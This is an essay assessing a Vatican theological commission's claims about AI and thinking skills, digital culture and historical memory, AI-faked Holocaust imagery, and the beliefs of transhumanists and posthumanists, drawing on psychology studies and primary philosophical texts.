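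*Cognitive Debt* (2026), an economic model of AI use, defines "cognitive capital" as what a person can do unaided. "Cognitive debt" is the gap between that ability and what the person's tasks require, which AI covers for the time being. The gap can widen without any loss of ability. If a law firm gives a junior lawyer harder cases because she has an AI assistant, she takes on cognitive debt even if she is as good a lawyer as before. This becomes a problem for her only if the assistant fails or she has to judge whether its advice is right.

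To show that people have lost an ability, researchers would need to measure it before those people start using AI and again after months of use, and compare the results with those of a group that didn't use AI. They should also check how quickly the skill comes back, because someone who recovers their long division after an afternoon of practice has lost very little. The MIT study had no test of unaided writing before the students began using ChatGPT, so it couldn't measure a decline.

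The closest thing to such a test comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun to use an AI system that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In examinations done without the system, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The doctors were experienced, so if the system caused the decline, they had lost some of a skill they already had. But the study wasn't randomised, and the clinics had also become much busier, which could have made the doctors less thorough.

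Aviation has had automation for longer, and pilots have lost some skills more than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off the automatic systems. The pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well, even though they rarely did so at work. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of where they were and working out what to do next. Pilots who usually let their minds wander while the autopilot flew had the most difficulty. People who supervise a machine seem to keep a mental skill only if they continue to think through the task while the machine does it.

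The pocket calculator is a more reassuring precedent, and calculation is the first item on the commission's list. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies in 1986 and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and often improved them. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine, when sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils who were still learning the basics. The Turkish experiment also suggests that delegation does most harm before someone has learned the skill, which is a reason to worry more about pupils than about adults who already have it.

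A chatbot can take over more of a pupil's thinking than a calculator can, because the pupil can hand it the whole question instead of having to decide what to calculate. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* reports a survey of 299 science and engineering students and proposes a cycle in which delegation weakens students' ability to work alone, which makes them delegate more. This is plausible, but a single survey can't show a cycle, because researchers would have to follow the same students over time.

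The commission's claim that relying on chatbots "could" weaken mental agility is about right. Several experiments now show that learners take in less when AI gives them answers. For people who already have a skill, there are warning signs in particular jobs, but no good evidence of a general decline in the ability to think.

### Does AI narrow what counts as knowledge?

The commission says the greatest danger is that AI "could effectively decide what is permissible to know". None of these experiments tests this, because in each one the researchers decided beforehand what would count as knowing something, such as solving an equation or finding a fault in code, and then measured it.

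People set school timetables, so AI would have to influence what they decide to teach. The commission doesn't explain how, but its argument is probably that universities will come to rely on AI for research and teaching, and so give more time and money to the questions it answers quickly and reliably. Questions that AI can't settle, such as whether a war is just or whether life has a purpose, would gradually lose their place. Students would then conclude that nobody can know the answers to such questions and that people merely have opinions.

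But chatbots process these questions all the time. They will discuss Thomas Aquinas's view of the soul as readily as trigonometry. The commission's description fits an older kind of data analysis, in which researchers had to turn a question into numbers before a computer could process it. Its claim that correlations are replacing theories also fits that older kind of analysis. The commission has a point about some scientific uses of AI, such as the program AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins very accurately without giving biologists a theory of how they fold. But the mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 are more than correlations. Scientists also used correlations long before computers. Johannes Kepler found the pattern in the planets' movements in the early seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton explained it decades later.

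The fear is more convincing if it is about favoring subjects where computers can check the answers. A university that wants quick results from AI has a reason to fund mathematics and software, and philosophy departments may get less money even if chatbots discuss philosophy well.

Chatbots may also lead pupils to think that ethics is a matter of taste, as the commission fears. Developers usually train chatbots to be even-handed on disputed moral questions, so they set out several positions without endorsing one. That's sensible for a product with a billion users, but a pupil who always gets a definite answer in chemistry and a list of opinions in ethics could easily draw that conclusion. Good teachers often keep their own views to themselves too, but they make the pupil defend a position and look for weaknesses in the defence. A chatbot can do this if asked, but the classroom experiments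 suggest that many pupils will ask for the answer instead.

The attitude that worries the theologians is much older than AI, so AI can't be its main cause. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer argued in 1936 that statements about morality and God are neither true nor false. The commission quotes Pope Francis complaining in 2013 that people count as true only "what works and what makes life easier" (note 72). The number of American students taking humanities degrees fell by roughly a quarter between 2012 and 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. Worries about jobs and debt are a likelier explanation. AI may strengthen the trend, or weaken it if employers start to value judgement more because machines have made technical work cheap.

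Schools' efforts to stop cheating could narrow education sooner than any change in people's beliefs about knowledge does. Because a chatbot can write a homework essay, many teachers now rely on supervised exams. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that sales of the booklets American students use for handwritten exams had risen 80 per cent over two years at the University of California, Berkeley. These exams suit questions with short, definite answers much better than long arguments that students revise over several weeks, and people usually learn philosophy and theology by working on such arguments. Oral exams would test understanding better, but they take a lot of teachers' time, so poorer schools will find them hardest to afford.

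These subjects are worth teaching for a good practical reason that doesn't depend on faith. If institutions use AI to help decide who gets medical care or a loan, someone has to be able to say when a decision is unjust and explain why. People who have learned to think of justice as a matter of taste will find it hard to object to a system that its owners can show to be accurate. This argument supports teaching ethics, and probably the philosophy behind it. It is a weaker argument for teaching theology, which the commission puts on the same list. People doubted that anyone has knowledge of God long before computers existed, and someone can share that doubt while believing that there are right and wrong answers about justice.

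## Does digital culture weaken historical memory?

The International Theological Commission also argues, in nn. 65-75, that digital culture is dissolving an "anamnestic culture", one sustained by remembering, and leaving people in "a present closed in on itself" (n. 68). Jewish families remember in this sense at Passover, when they retell the escape from Egypt as something that happened to them. Catholics do so at Mass, when they recall the death and resurrection of Christ.

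"Quo vadis, humanitas?" says that a people's sense of its history helps to form its identity (n. 65). In a culture of memory, people pass that history on and explain it to one another. Now they look things up in immense collections of data that software organises by probability. According to the document, this discourages them from asking what caused an event or what it meant. It also puts every period on the same screen, so that past and present appear side by side like places on a map, which the document calls a "spatialisation of the world".

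*Quo vadis, humanitas?* states, "Computers do not remember; they merely store data." A server can keep a soldier's letter from 1916 and deliver it in a second. When his great-granddaughter reads it aloud at a family funeral, she connects it with her own life and may act differently because of it. The document warns of a society that keeps all such letters but has few people who connect them with their own lives.

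The commission also warns of a "bad infinity", a phrase from the German philosopher Hegel, whom it doesn't name. Hegel meant something that continues without ever forming a complete whole, like the series 1, 2, 3 and so on. A social media feed is similar, since a user can scroll for an hour and be no nearer the end. By an "end" the commission also means a goal, which for Christians is eternal life with God, and without a goal the present can go on forever but lead to nothing beyond itself.

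### Augustine, Metz and Lasch

*Quo vadis, humanitas?* says that people hold time together in their minds (n. 67) and cites Augustine's *Confessions*, written around 400, without explaining his argument. Augustine asked how anyone can measure time when the past no longer exists, the future doesn't exist yet and the present has no length. He answered that the mind does it by remembering, attending and expecting. Before he recites a psalm he knows, he expects the whole of it. As he recites, more of it passes into memory and less remains to expect. He thought the same was true of a whole life and of all human history.

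This helps explain the commission's claim that a present without a past has no future, since someone who has lost their place in a psalm can't tell what comes next. But anyone who can follow a song has the kind of memory Augustine describes, and websites can't take it away, so his account doesn't settle whether a society remembers its past.

Here the commission relies on Johann Baptist Metz, a German priest and theologian. The German army conscripted Metz at sixteen, near the end of the Second World War. One night his commander sent him to headquarters with a message, and he returned to find everyone in his company dead. Metz later insisted that Christians must never do theology with their backs to Auschwitz. He called the memory of suffering "dangerous" because it challenges histories in which the winners treat the victims as necessary sacrifices for progress. In his view the dead have a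 claim on the living, and people who forget them add to the injustice. Storing every victim's name in a database does not mean that anyone acknowledges that claim.

The document takes its idea of the self that withdraws from the American historian Christopher Lasch (n. 69). In *The Minimal Self* (1984), he argued that people who face dangers they can't influence, such as nuclear war or the decisions of huge organisations, start to live as if under siege. They concentrate on getting through the day, avoid lasting commitments and stop looking far back or ahead. The commission applies this to people who depend on computer systems they can neither understand nor change.

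Lasch wrote before the web existed, and the Metz essays the commission cites date from 1967 to 1997. If the two men were right, people were losing their sense of history before most of them had a computer, so digital technology can't be the original cause.

### Prosperity, science and nationalism

The commission itself lists some older causes of forgetting. The first, which comes from the Bible, is that people who become prosperous forget the God who rescued them and neglect the poor (n. 70). Other people believe that science can solve every problem and so free them from painful memories. Still others are resigned and want to "move forward" without asking where. The commission also blames the globalised economy and its mass-produced culture (n. 71).

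West Germany is a counterexample to two of these explanations. In the 1950s, few people there wanted to talk about Nazi crimes. In January 1979, when the country was far richer, about 20 million people watched *Holocaust*, a drama series made for American commercial television, and many families discussed the subject for the first time. Later that year parliament abolished the time limit on prosecuting murder, so that Nazi killers could still face trial.

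The commission warns that forgetting the past leaves room for "forms of revisionism and denialism", which people use to gain power or justify conflicts (n. 70). *Rewriting the past, endangering the future* (2026), from EDMO, a European network that monitors disinformation, describes nationalist propaganda that has continued since the death of the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić. His forces murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica in July 1995, and many Serbian nationalists still deny that this was genocide.

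But Mladić remembered history. As he entered Srebrenica, he told a television camera that the time had come for revenge on "the Turks", and he recalled a Serbian uprising of 1804. He had learned that memory from a living tradition, and he used it to justify murder. Metz thought the Yugoslav wars showed what happens when each people remembers only its own suffering, and he wanted Christians to remember the suffering of others, including that of their enemies. Without this distinction, the commission's argument in n. 70 seems to recommend more memory of any kind.

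### Do people remember less of what they can look up?

Psychologists have tested whether people remember less when they expect a computer to store the information. But evidence about individuals doesn't show whether a society is forgetting its history, since a country may commemorate a battle whose date most citizens would have to look up.

In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments in *Science*. In one, people typed trivia into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the facts later remembered more of them than those who believed it would save them. The researchers also found that people could be better at remembering where to find a fact than the fact itself. They compared the internet to a friend or colleague whom we rely on to know certain things.

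Their first experiment tested a different idea, that hard questions make people think of the internet. After trying to answer hard trivia questions, students took longer to name the colour of words such as "Google", as if the words distracted them. In 2018, a large replication project repeated this with 234 people and found no clear effect. Sparrow objected to the design, partly because some of the computer terms had become obsolete since the original experiment in 2006. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions…*, used current words such as "WhatsApp" and "hotspot". The results from 89 participants were five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

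FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one failed replication of the 2011 paper and no successful ones. That could mislead readers, because the failed attempt covered only the colour-naming experiment. The finding about memory has held up better. KQED, an American public broadcaster, describes a 2021 study at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in which people who expected to see their saved facts again remembered fewer of them. This happened only after a practice round had shown them that saving worked.

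The benefits also depend on trust. Saving one file helps people remember the next only if they believe the first is safe, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*. People seem to stop keeping information in mind when they are confident that a machine has stored it, which is sensible if the machine works.

These experiments didn't involve searching the internet. In five later experiments, Matthew Fisher and colleagues had some people search online for material for a quiz and gave others the same material directly. The searchers learned less, though they were at least as confident. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, people who relied on looking back at a pattern copied it faster but remembered less of it. The results were more mixed when they knew a memory test was coming, so intending to remember probably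 makes a difference.

Reviews of the research are less alarming than the phrase "digital amnesia", which a cybersecurity company popularized in 2015. *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026) combined earlier experiments on people who used aids such as notes and reminders. The aids helped more when people had to use them than when they could choose whether to, and they narrowed the differences between people with good and bad memories. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons involving 30,889 people and found a moderate effect of heavy internet searching. But their average is hard to interpret because it combines memory tests with brain measurements and people's confidence in their own intelligence.

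Relying on outside storage carries a risk for historical memory, because people who remember nothing of a record can't check whether it has been changed. In 2019, Evan Risko and colleagues let people save lists of words in a computer file, then secretly added a word. Most people didn't notice, and many later accepted the extra word as one of their own.

### What happens to a society's knowledge of history

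The best long-run figures I would trust for a whole country's young people come from American schools.

In a national test of 13- and 14-year-olds, the average history score rose from 259 in 1994 to 267 in 2014, on a scale of 0 to 500, and then fell to 258 in 2022. Knowledge therefore improved during the first twenty years of the web. The fall coincided with both the spread of smartphones among children and pandemic school closures. Ignorance of history is much older than the internet. When the *New York Times* tested 7,000 college freshmen in 1943, only 6 per cent could name the thirteen original colonies.

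The theologians are concerned with what the past means to people, and test scores measure only knowledge of facts. Still, it would be surprising if a society lost its sense of history while its children were learning more history.

### Fabricated pictures of the camps

AI has made it much easier to falsify the past. In January 2026, German concentration camp memorials and other institutions published an open letter, *Consistent action against AI generated Holocaust distortions on social media platforms* (Arolsen Archives), which describes invented scenes such as reunions between prisoners and their liberators, or children crying behind barbed wire. Some accounts post them to earn advertising money, others to blur the facts or swap the roles of victim and perpetrator. CBS News quotes a memorial official on pictures of "well-fed prisoners" meant to suggest that conditions in the camps weren't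 so bad.

In *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* ("AI slop writes history"), Possin (2026) analysed 100 fake Facebook posts from the summer of 2026, mainly about the Neuengamme camp near Hamburg. Most told hopeful, heroic stories of liberation and solidarity. At least 42,900 people died in Neuengamme and its satellite camps, so even these sympathetic posts give readers a false idea of the place. Facebook had labelled only 34 per cent of the posts, and 16 per cent of the videos, as AI-generated. Many Facebook users can't tell that these scenes are fiction, whereas the viewers of *Holocaust* in 1979 knew they were watching actors.

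Some posts attach false stories to real people. Summers, in *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, asked Peter Kraus, a retired doctor in Queensland, about a post with a photograph that was supposedly of him aged eight but wasn't. The post also gave the wrong country of birth and described him as deported to Auschwitz, although his family's train never arrived there because bombing had destroyed a bridge. "It is made up, but not totally", Kraus said. He could correct the post because he was alive and had written a memoir. Most victims of the camps can't correct false stories about themselves, and soon no survivors will be left to do so.

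A digitised archive doesn't prevent this, and it can supply material for it. According to Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media*, a Facebook page took the Auschwitz Memorial's facts about named victims and added AI portraits. One portrait replaced a genuine photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong that the memorial had published.

These cases support the theologians' warning about falsified history, but the motive is often different. The theologians expect people to rewrite the past for power or to justify conflicts. Most of the accounts that Summers examined were run from Pakistan, and their owners seem to have wanted clicks. The commission's complaint about commercial culture in n. 71 fits these accounts better than its warning about denial in n. 70.

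Genuine data can also mislead without AI. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined a claim that more Christians than Jews died at Auschwitz. The claim relied on a real table of religions from the camp's "Death Books", but the books cover only registered prisoners, and the SS sent most Jews straight from the trains to the gas chambers without registering them. This is a good example of what the theologians mean by stored data without memory, because an accurate table was used to support a false claim.

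Chatbots are another source of error. *The Mnemonic Paradox* (Makhortykh, 2026) describes a 2025 survey in which 18.6 per cent of Americans and 12.7 per cent of Germans said they had used chatbots to learn about the Holocaust. Makhortykh, who researches AI and memory, warns that chatbots can distort events even when asked ordinary questions, and that users who get an answer have little reason to visit an archive's website.

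Nobody appears to have measured whether all this has made the public remember less. Possin counted posts but did not measure whether they changed anyone's mind, and memorial staff mostly report what they see. The staff worry most that people who have seen many fakes will start to doubt real photographs, which would do more damage than any single false story.

### What archives and AI have recovered

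Makhortykh also points out that more good information about the Holocaust is available than ever, because institutions have digitised their records. The Arolsen Archives have put tens of millions of documents about Nazi victims online, so relatives abroad can find a deportation list without travelling to Germany. In their open letter, the memorials accept that AI can be useful in teaching history.

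AI can also help people read texts that few could read before. Ithaca, a program from Google DeepMind, suggests missing words in damaged Greek inscriptions. In a 2022 test, historians restored 25 per cent of the gaps correctly on their own and 72 per cent with the program. Researchers at Roma Tre University have trained software to transcribe medieval papal registers in the Vatican's archive, which has about 85 kilometres of shelves. In 2023 and 2024, students used machine learning to read columns of a Herculaneum scroll that nobody had been able to read since the eruption of Vesuvius turned it to charcoal in the year 79.

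The theologians can reply that a transcript becomes a memory only when someone reads it and cares about it. But the kind of remembrance Metz wanted depends on stored records. At Srebrenica, the killers moved bodies between mass graves to hide them. Investigators used DNA to identify almost 7,000 victims, and prosecutors used documents and intercepted conversations to convict Mladić of genocide. The families' memories alone might not have been enough to counter organised denial.

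### Do AI systems only store?

The commission's sentence about computers describes a hard disk well, but not a language model. A language model can reproduce only a small part of its training text word for word. When someone asks it about the Battle of Verdun, it generates an answer instead of retrieving a document. People also reconstruct what they remember. In 1932, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described how English readers who retold a Native American story dropped its strangest details and turned the canoes into boats. Language models make similar mistakes when they fill a gap with something plausible. A machine that only stored the documents would often be more useful to a historian.

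Some chatbots also keep notes on their users. If a woman mentions in March that her father was a refugee, the chatbot may bring it up in June. This is more than storage, because the software has selected a detail, kept it and used it at a suitable moment. But it adds the note to the text that the model processes before answering, so the model relies on a written record of the earlier conversation rather than a memory of it.

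Even that comparison doesn't leave a sharp line between storing and remembering. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that if a man with Alzheimer's disease relies on a notebook as others rely on their brains, the notebook is part of his memory. The theologians could answer that the notebook's owner has lived through a past and a chatbot hasn't. That difference matters for personal memories, but less for historical memory, because no pupil today lived through the Holocaust either. She learns about it from records and from other people. But she can feel that she owes the victims something, and there is no good reason to think a chatbot does. The difference that matters to Metz is therefore one of obligation, which the contrast between storing and remembering doesn't quite capture.

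### A history with an origin and a goal

The commission's remedy is to recover the origin and goal of history (n. 72). Christians believe that God entered history at a particular time and place in Jesus, and that history is moving towards a fulfilment that God has promised (n. 73). This "end" is a purpose that already gives meaning to the present, so people have a reason to act now instead of waiting. The theologians add that this shared goal doesn't cancel the histories of particular peoples or make them all alike (n. 74). Their model is the Magnificat, Mary's song in the Gospel of Luke, in which she thanks God for the present, recalls his mercy to earlier generations and expects later ones to call her blessed (n. 75). Historians can't confirm or refute such a goal, and people without this faith can still honour the dead and learn from them. But the belief does answer whether any justice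 is still to come for the victims of history, a question that troubled Metz and that historical records can't settle.

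## What do transhumanists and posthumanists believe?

Transhumanists also believe that human life can be transformed, but they expect people to do it with technology instead of waiting for God to do it. Posthumanists, most of whom are academics in the humanities, want people to stop treating humans as the standard for judging everything else. Outsiders often confuse the two groups, although many posthumanists object to transhumanism about as strongly as the Vatican's theologians do.

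The word "posthuman" causes much of the confusion because the two groups use it differently. For transhumanists, a posthuman is a possible future being with abilities far beyond ours. Most posthumanists use the word for a new way of thinking about existing people. Bostrom (2003), a Swedish philosopher who wrote the *Transhumanist FAQ* for the movement's main association, rejects the second use. He calls the idea that we could become posthuman by changing our self-image "a confusion or corruption of the original meaning".

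### Where transhumanism came from

Bostrom (2005) writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that the wish for new abilities is as old as the human species. Some of the movement's forerunners were religious. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (2013), Max More quotes the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola, who imagined God telling Adam to choose his own form. More also includes among the forerunners Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker who wanted scientists to raise the dead. He mentions Dante's verb for passing beyond the human, *transumanar*, which the International Theological Commission uses for what God's grace does to people (n. 24).

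The biologist Julian Huxley wrote a short chapter called "Transhumanism" in 1957, but the organised movement began around 1990, when Max More used the word to name a philosophy. His Extropy Institute ran a magazine, an email list and conferences. The World Transhumanist Association followed in 1998 and now calls itself Humanity+. Many early members were libertarians, though More writes that left-leaning "technoprogressives" had become just as well known by the time *The Transhumanist Reader* was published.

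### The argument for becoming posthuman

The commission's first source on the movement is Bostrom's essay *Transhumanist Values* (2003), which it cites from a 2005 reprint. Bostrom begins with chimpanzees, who can't imagine what it is like to do philosophy or live in a human society. Our brains also have limits, so there may be experiences and ways of living that we can't imagine, some of them extremely valuable. He thinks this possibility is serious enough to give people a reason to find out.

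Bostrom argues that we may have reason to care about values we can't understand. He uses a theory from the American philosopher David Lewis, which holds that something is valuable for you if you would want to want it when you knew it fully and were thinking clearly. For example, a boy who finds Beethoven boring may still have a reason to learn the piano. Some posthuman values may likewise already be ours without our knowing it, so Bostrom denies that transhumanists must prefer posthumans to human beings.

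Transhumanists' first practical aim is a longer healthy life. Bostrom points out that curing all heart disease and cancer would add only six or seven years to life expectancy, so he wants medicine that slows or reverses ageing itself. Some transhumanists also sign up for cryonics, in which a company stores a dead person's body at -196°C in the hope that future doctors can revive it, which nobody can do yet. Other enhancements would improve memory, mood and self-control, or add new senses, such as the ability to see infrared light. Bostrom wants each adult to be free to accept or refuse enhancements, and he wants everyone to have the opportunity to use them, not only a rich elite.

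Mind uploading is the most radical proposal. In the *Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom describes scanning a brain in enough detail to record how its roughly 100 billion nerve cells connect. Technicians would also need a model of how each type of cell responds to signals, and a computer powerful enough to run the whole system. Alternatively, surgeons might replace the cells one at a time with artificial parts until none of the original brain was left.

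It is hard to say whether an uploaded mind would still be you. Bostrom reports that many philosophers who have studied the question think you could survive if your memories, values and dispositions carried on and your earlier states caused the later ones. But a computer could run two copies of the same upload, and both would meet those conditions. He admits that nobody knows which copy would own your house or be married to your spouse.

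Uploading a person is far beyond current science. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how the cells behave.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is more confident and gives dates. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that AI will match human intelligence by 2029. He thinks tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will start connecting brains to computers in the 2030s, and that by 2045 people will have merged with AI and become a million times more intelligent. He also expects that from around 2030, medicine will add at least a year to the life expectancy of careful people every year. From 1840 to 2000, life expectancy in the world's longest-lived country rose by only about three months a year. Progress in AI has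 made Kurzweil's 2029 prediction look much more reasonable than when he proposed it in 1999, but it is weak evidence for his predictions about nanorobots and ageing. Other transhumanists don't have to accept his timetable, and More says that no specific prediction is essential to the philosophy.

### Who promotes these ideas now

Kurzweil joined Google in 2012, and the heads of several other AI companies hold some transhumanist views, though few of them use the label. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2017 that a merger of people and machines was "probably our best-case scenario". He has invested $180 million in a company that hopes to add ten healthy years to human life. He also co-founded Merge Labs, which aims to connect brains with computers and announced in January 2026 that it had raised about $250 million, partly from OpenAI. Elon Musk founded Neuralink with a similar long-term aim, although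 its first patients were paralysed people who use its implants to control a computer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in a 2024 essay that AI could help to double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He thought uploading was almost certainly possible in principle but would take longer.

Outside the AI industry, the best-known enthusiast is probably Bryan Johnson, an American entrepreneur who spends a fortune trying not to age and runs a movement called "Don't Die". Humanity+ is still active, as are several cryonics companies. Transhumanism lost its most prestigious academic base in 2024, when Oxford University closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

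In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter (2026) believes that technology bosses "love the idea of cyborgisation" and want to move minds into computers because they are making the planet unfit for bodies. He names no one and gives no evidence of this motive. The companies listed above have invested in longevity research and brain implants, which are useful only to people who still have a body.

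### What posthumanists criticise

Herbrechter is a posthumanist, and his complaint is typical of a movement that began in literature departments. Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, traces the term to a 1977 essay by the literary critic Ihab Hassan, which makes the academic usage older than the organised transhumanist movement. Feminist critics developed the idea in the 1990s, drawing on Donna Haraway's 1985 "Cyborg Manifesto". Haraway meant her cyborg, part organism and part machine, as a political image rather than a proposal for implants. It stands for anyone who doesn't fit a neat division between man and woman, human and animal, or nature and technology.

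Rosi Braidotti, an Italian-Australian philosopher who taught for many years at Utrecht, criticizes two ideas. The first, discussed in *Transversal Posthumanities* (Braidotti, 2019), is the humanist ideal of "Man" as the measure of all things. She argues that European thinkers presented this ideal as universal but had a particular kind of man in mind, and that they ranked women and non-European peoples lower the more they differed from him. She thinks admitting more people to the category isn't enough, because the standard itself was wrong.

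Braidotti also criticizes the belief that human beings rank above every other species. *The Posthuman*, one of two books by her that the commission cites, starts from a "nature–culture continuum", in which no clear line separates what is natural in us from what is cultural or technical. People depend on other living things, the climate and their tools, and she thinks scholars should study people as part of that network. She keeps the idea of a person who thinks and acts, which some writers conclude we can do without, but she wants a new account of that person as someone with a body and a place in the world who exists through relationships.

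Cary Wolfe, an American professor of English, comes to similar conclusions through the study of animals and disability. One of his examples is Temple Grandin, an autistic designer of livestock equipment who thinks in pictures rather than words. Grandin believes this helps her notice things that frighten cattle and that other people miss. If so, Wolfe suggests, it is a mistake to regard humans or animals that don't think in language as falling short. Wolfe (2010), in *Cary Wolfe*, an essay introducing his book *What Is Posthumanism?*, describes his position as "not posthuman but rather posthumanist". According to the book's description on the website of CBHD, a Christian bioethics centre in the United States, he leaves behind humanism but not the human being with a body.

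The theologians should agree with some of this, since they also reject the idea that a person's worth depends on abilities such as speech or reasoning. But they conclude that every human being has infinite dignity, while Wolfe wants to extend moral concern to other species.

### Why posthumanists object to transhumanism

Transhumanists and posthumanists disagree first about humanism. Transhumanists are proud to continue the Enlightenment's faith in reason, progress and individual freedom, while posthumanists think this tradition is the problem. Ferrando calls transhumanism "ultra-humanism". In her view, transhumanists talk about improving "the human" as if everyone had always counted as human, and pay too little attention to people such as slaves, whom the law treated as property. Wolfe makes a similar objection, that transhumanists aren't posthuman enough. *Cary Wolfe, What is Posthumanism?*,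 a review of his book, reports his criticism of Bostrom, who grounds transhumanism in ideas of human perfectibility that go back to Renaissance humanism.

Ferrando also thinks that transhumanists expect too much from technology. Much of the world's population is still struggling to survive, she writes, so a philosophy that sees the future mainly as a series of technical upgrades is for the comfortable. The commission makes almost the same complaint in n. 63. Ferrando is equally clear that machines shouldn't take over the privileged position that human beings give up. She uses space travel to show how the two movements differ. Posthumanists can accept that people may move to other planets, but because of the history of empire they can't support "space colonization", a phrase transhumanists use freely.

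The American critic Katherine Hayles objected to uploading in particular. Her 1999 book *How We Became Posthuman* begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec's proposal to transfer a mind to a computer, which appalled her. Her nightmare was a world of posthumans who "regard their bodies as fashion accessories rather than the ground of being". The theologians make a very similar criticism in n. 47 of people who treat the body as a thing they own. Hayles didn't think this outcome was inevitable. *Man Saved by Wolfe*, another review, quotes her hope that people can develop versions of the posthuman that help humans and other forms of life to survive.

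### Is transhumanism "naively uncritical"?

The commission describes the movements separately in nn. 14-15 and admits that their definitions are "somewhat fluid". In its notes it cites primary texts by Bostrom, More, Kurzweil, Braidotti, Wolfe and Ferrando, which many critics of these movements never do. It also correctly identifies the main difference, which is that only transhumanists keep the human individual at the centre. But it quotes none of these authors in the two paragraphs, and it mixes its description of the movements' beliefs with its verdict on them.

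According to n. 14, transhumanists hold an "ideological and naively uncritical view" of scientific and technological progress. This is hard to reconcile with the Bostrom essay that the commission cites in support. Bostrom writes that "Transhumanism does not entail technological optimism" and warns that people could misuse new technology so badly that intelligent life becomes extinct. He calls protection against such disasters the movement's "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement". The *Transhumanist FAQ* also has a long section on these dangers.

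Bostrom also sees a reason to hurry, because about 150,000 people die every day and each year of delay means that more of them miss the technology that might have saved them. How he balances speed against safety depends on whose interests he counts. In another paper from 2003, he argued that for a utilitarian who counts all future lives, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In 2026, he considered only people alive now, who will otherwise die of age or disease, and concluded that even a high risk of catastrophe from superintelligent AI is often worth accepting. Many readers will find this conclusion reckless, but it is not "naive", because he reached it by weighing the danger.

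Some of the loudest warnings about AI have come from transhumanists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who looked forward to superintelligence as a young member of the movement in the 1990s, now wants governments to stop companies from building it. He still hopes that people will find ways to make themselves more intelligent.

The commission's phrase fits other people better. In his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the investor Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the ideas he thinks people use to demoralise society and hold technology back. Some transhumanists also dislike Bostrom's caution. IEET, an institute with roots in the movement, published an essay that describes his treatment of existential risk as "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". Kurzweil falls somewhere in between, since his 2024 book has chapters called "Peril" and "Life Is Getting Exponentially Better".

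If the commission means that transhumanists don't question their goal, it has a better case. Bostrom rejects the idea that altering human nature could be hubris, and More writes that human nature has no "claim on our allegiance". They ask much more often how to overcome our limits safely than whether some limits are good for us. But Bostrom does worry that people chasing material gain could gradually lose meaningful relationships, and wonders whether a radically changed being would still be the same person.

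The word "immortality" in n. 14 is too strong for much of what transhumanists propose, because someone who never aged could still die in an accident, though Bostrom does suggest that an upload with backup copies might last as long as the universe. The commission also calls transhumanism "distinctly anthropocentric" in the same paragraph, and posthumanists agree. Bostrom's project does start from human wishes, but he condemns discrimination between species and wants to promote the well-being of animals and of any AI systems that can feel.

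The description becomes less accurate in n. 54, which attributes to both movements, without citing a source, the view that people must use every technical possibility to better their condition. Bostrom doesn't believe this. In the *Transhumanist FAQ*, he discourages enhancements that only give one person an advantage over another, such as extra height, and he would let the state stop parents from making genetic changes that clearly harm a child.

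### Is posthumanism an escape from the body?

In n. 15, the commission calls posthumanism a form of "escapism" that begins with "a radical devaluation of the human". The posthumanists it cites would not recognise themselves in this description. Braidotti writes that her idea of the posthuman is "far from being a mark of disregard for the human", and she wants scholars to deal with climate change, extinction and inequality. Ferrando describes people as parts of an ecosystem, so damage to it also harms them. The charge of escapism is odd because these writers repeatedly remind readers that they depend on soil, water and other species.

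The charge of devaluation is more understandable. Braidotti denies that human beings have a higher rank than other forms of life, and anyone who believes they do will see this as a loss. But she is trying to raise the standing of other beings, and of the people whom humanists once left out, rather than to lower everyone else's. Herbrechter says that posthumanism aims to criticise humanism and is "not about wanting to overcome or negate the human as such". He concedes that some posthumanism can amount to dehumanisation, especially where it serves the technology industry.

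A few writers fit the commission's description well. Patricia MacCormack, a philosopher in Cambridge, argued in *The Ahuman Manifesto* (2020) that people should stop having children and let the human species die out for the sake of other life. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, has said that AI will probably succeed humanity and that we should prepare for this instead of resisting it. The commission mentions neither of them. Herbrechter would class Sutton's view as transhumanism. Bostrom, however, insists that human beings "are not disposable" and that it would be wrong to replace them, even with very similar people.

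The clearest error is in n. 41, where the theologians apply their complaint about knowledge without a body to posthumanism as well as transhumanism. The complaint fits uploading, at least as its critics see it. Bostrom writes that some posthumans might "jettison their bodies altogether" and live as patterns of information on fast computer networks. But the posthumanist Braidotti holds that all knowledge comes from someone with a body in a particular place, and Hayles, another posthumanist, wrote a book against the idea that information can exist without a body.

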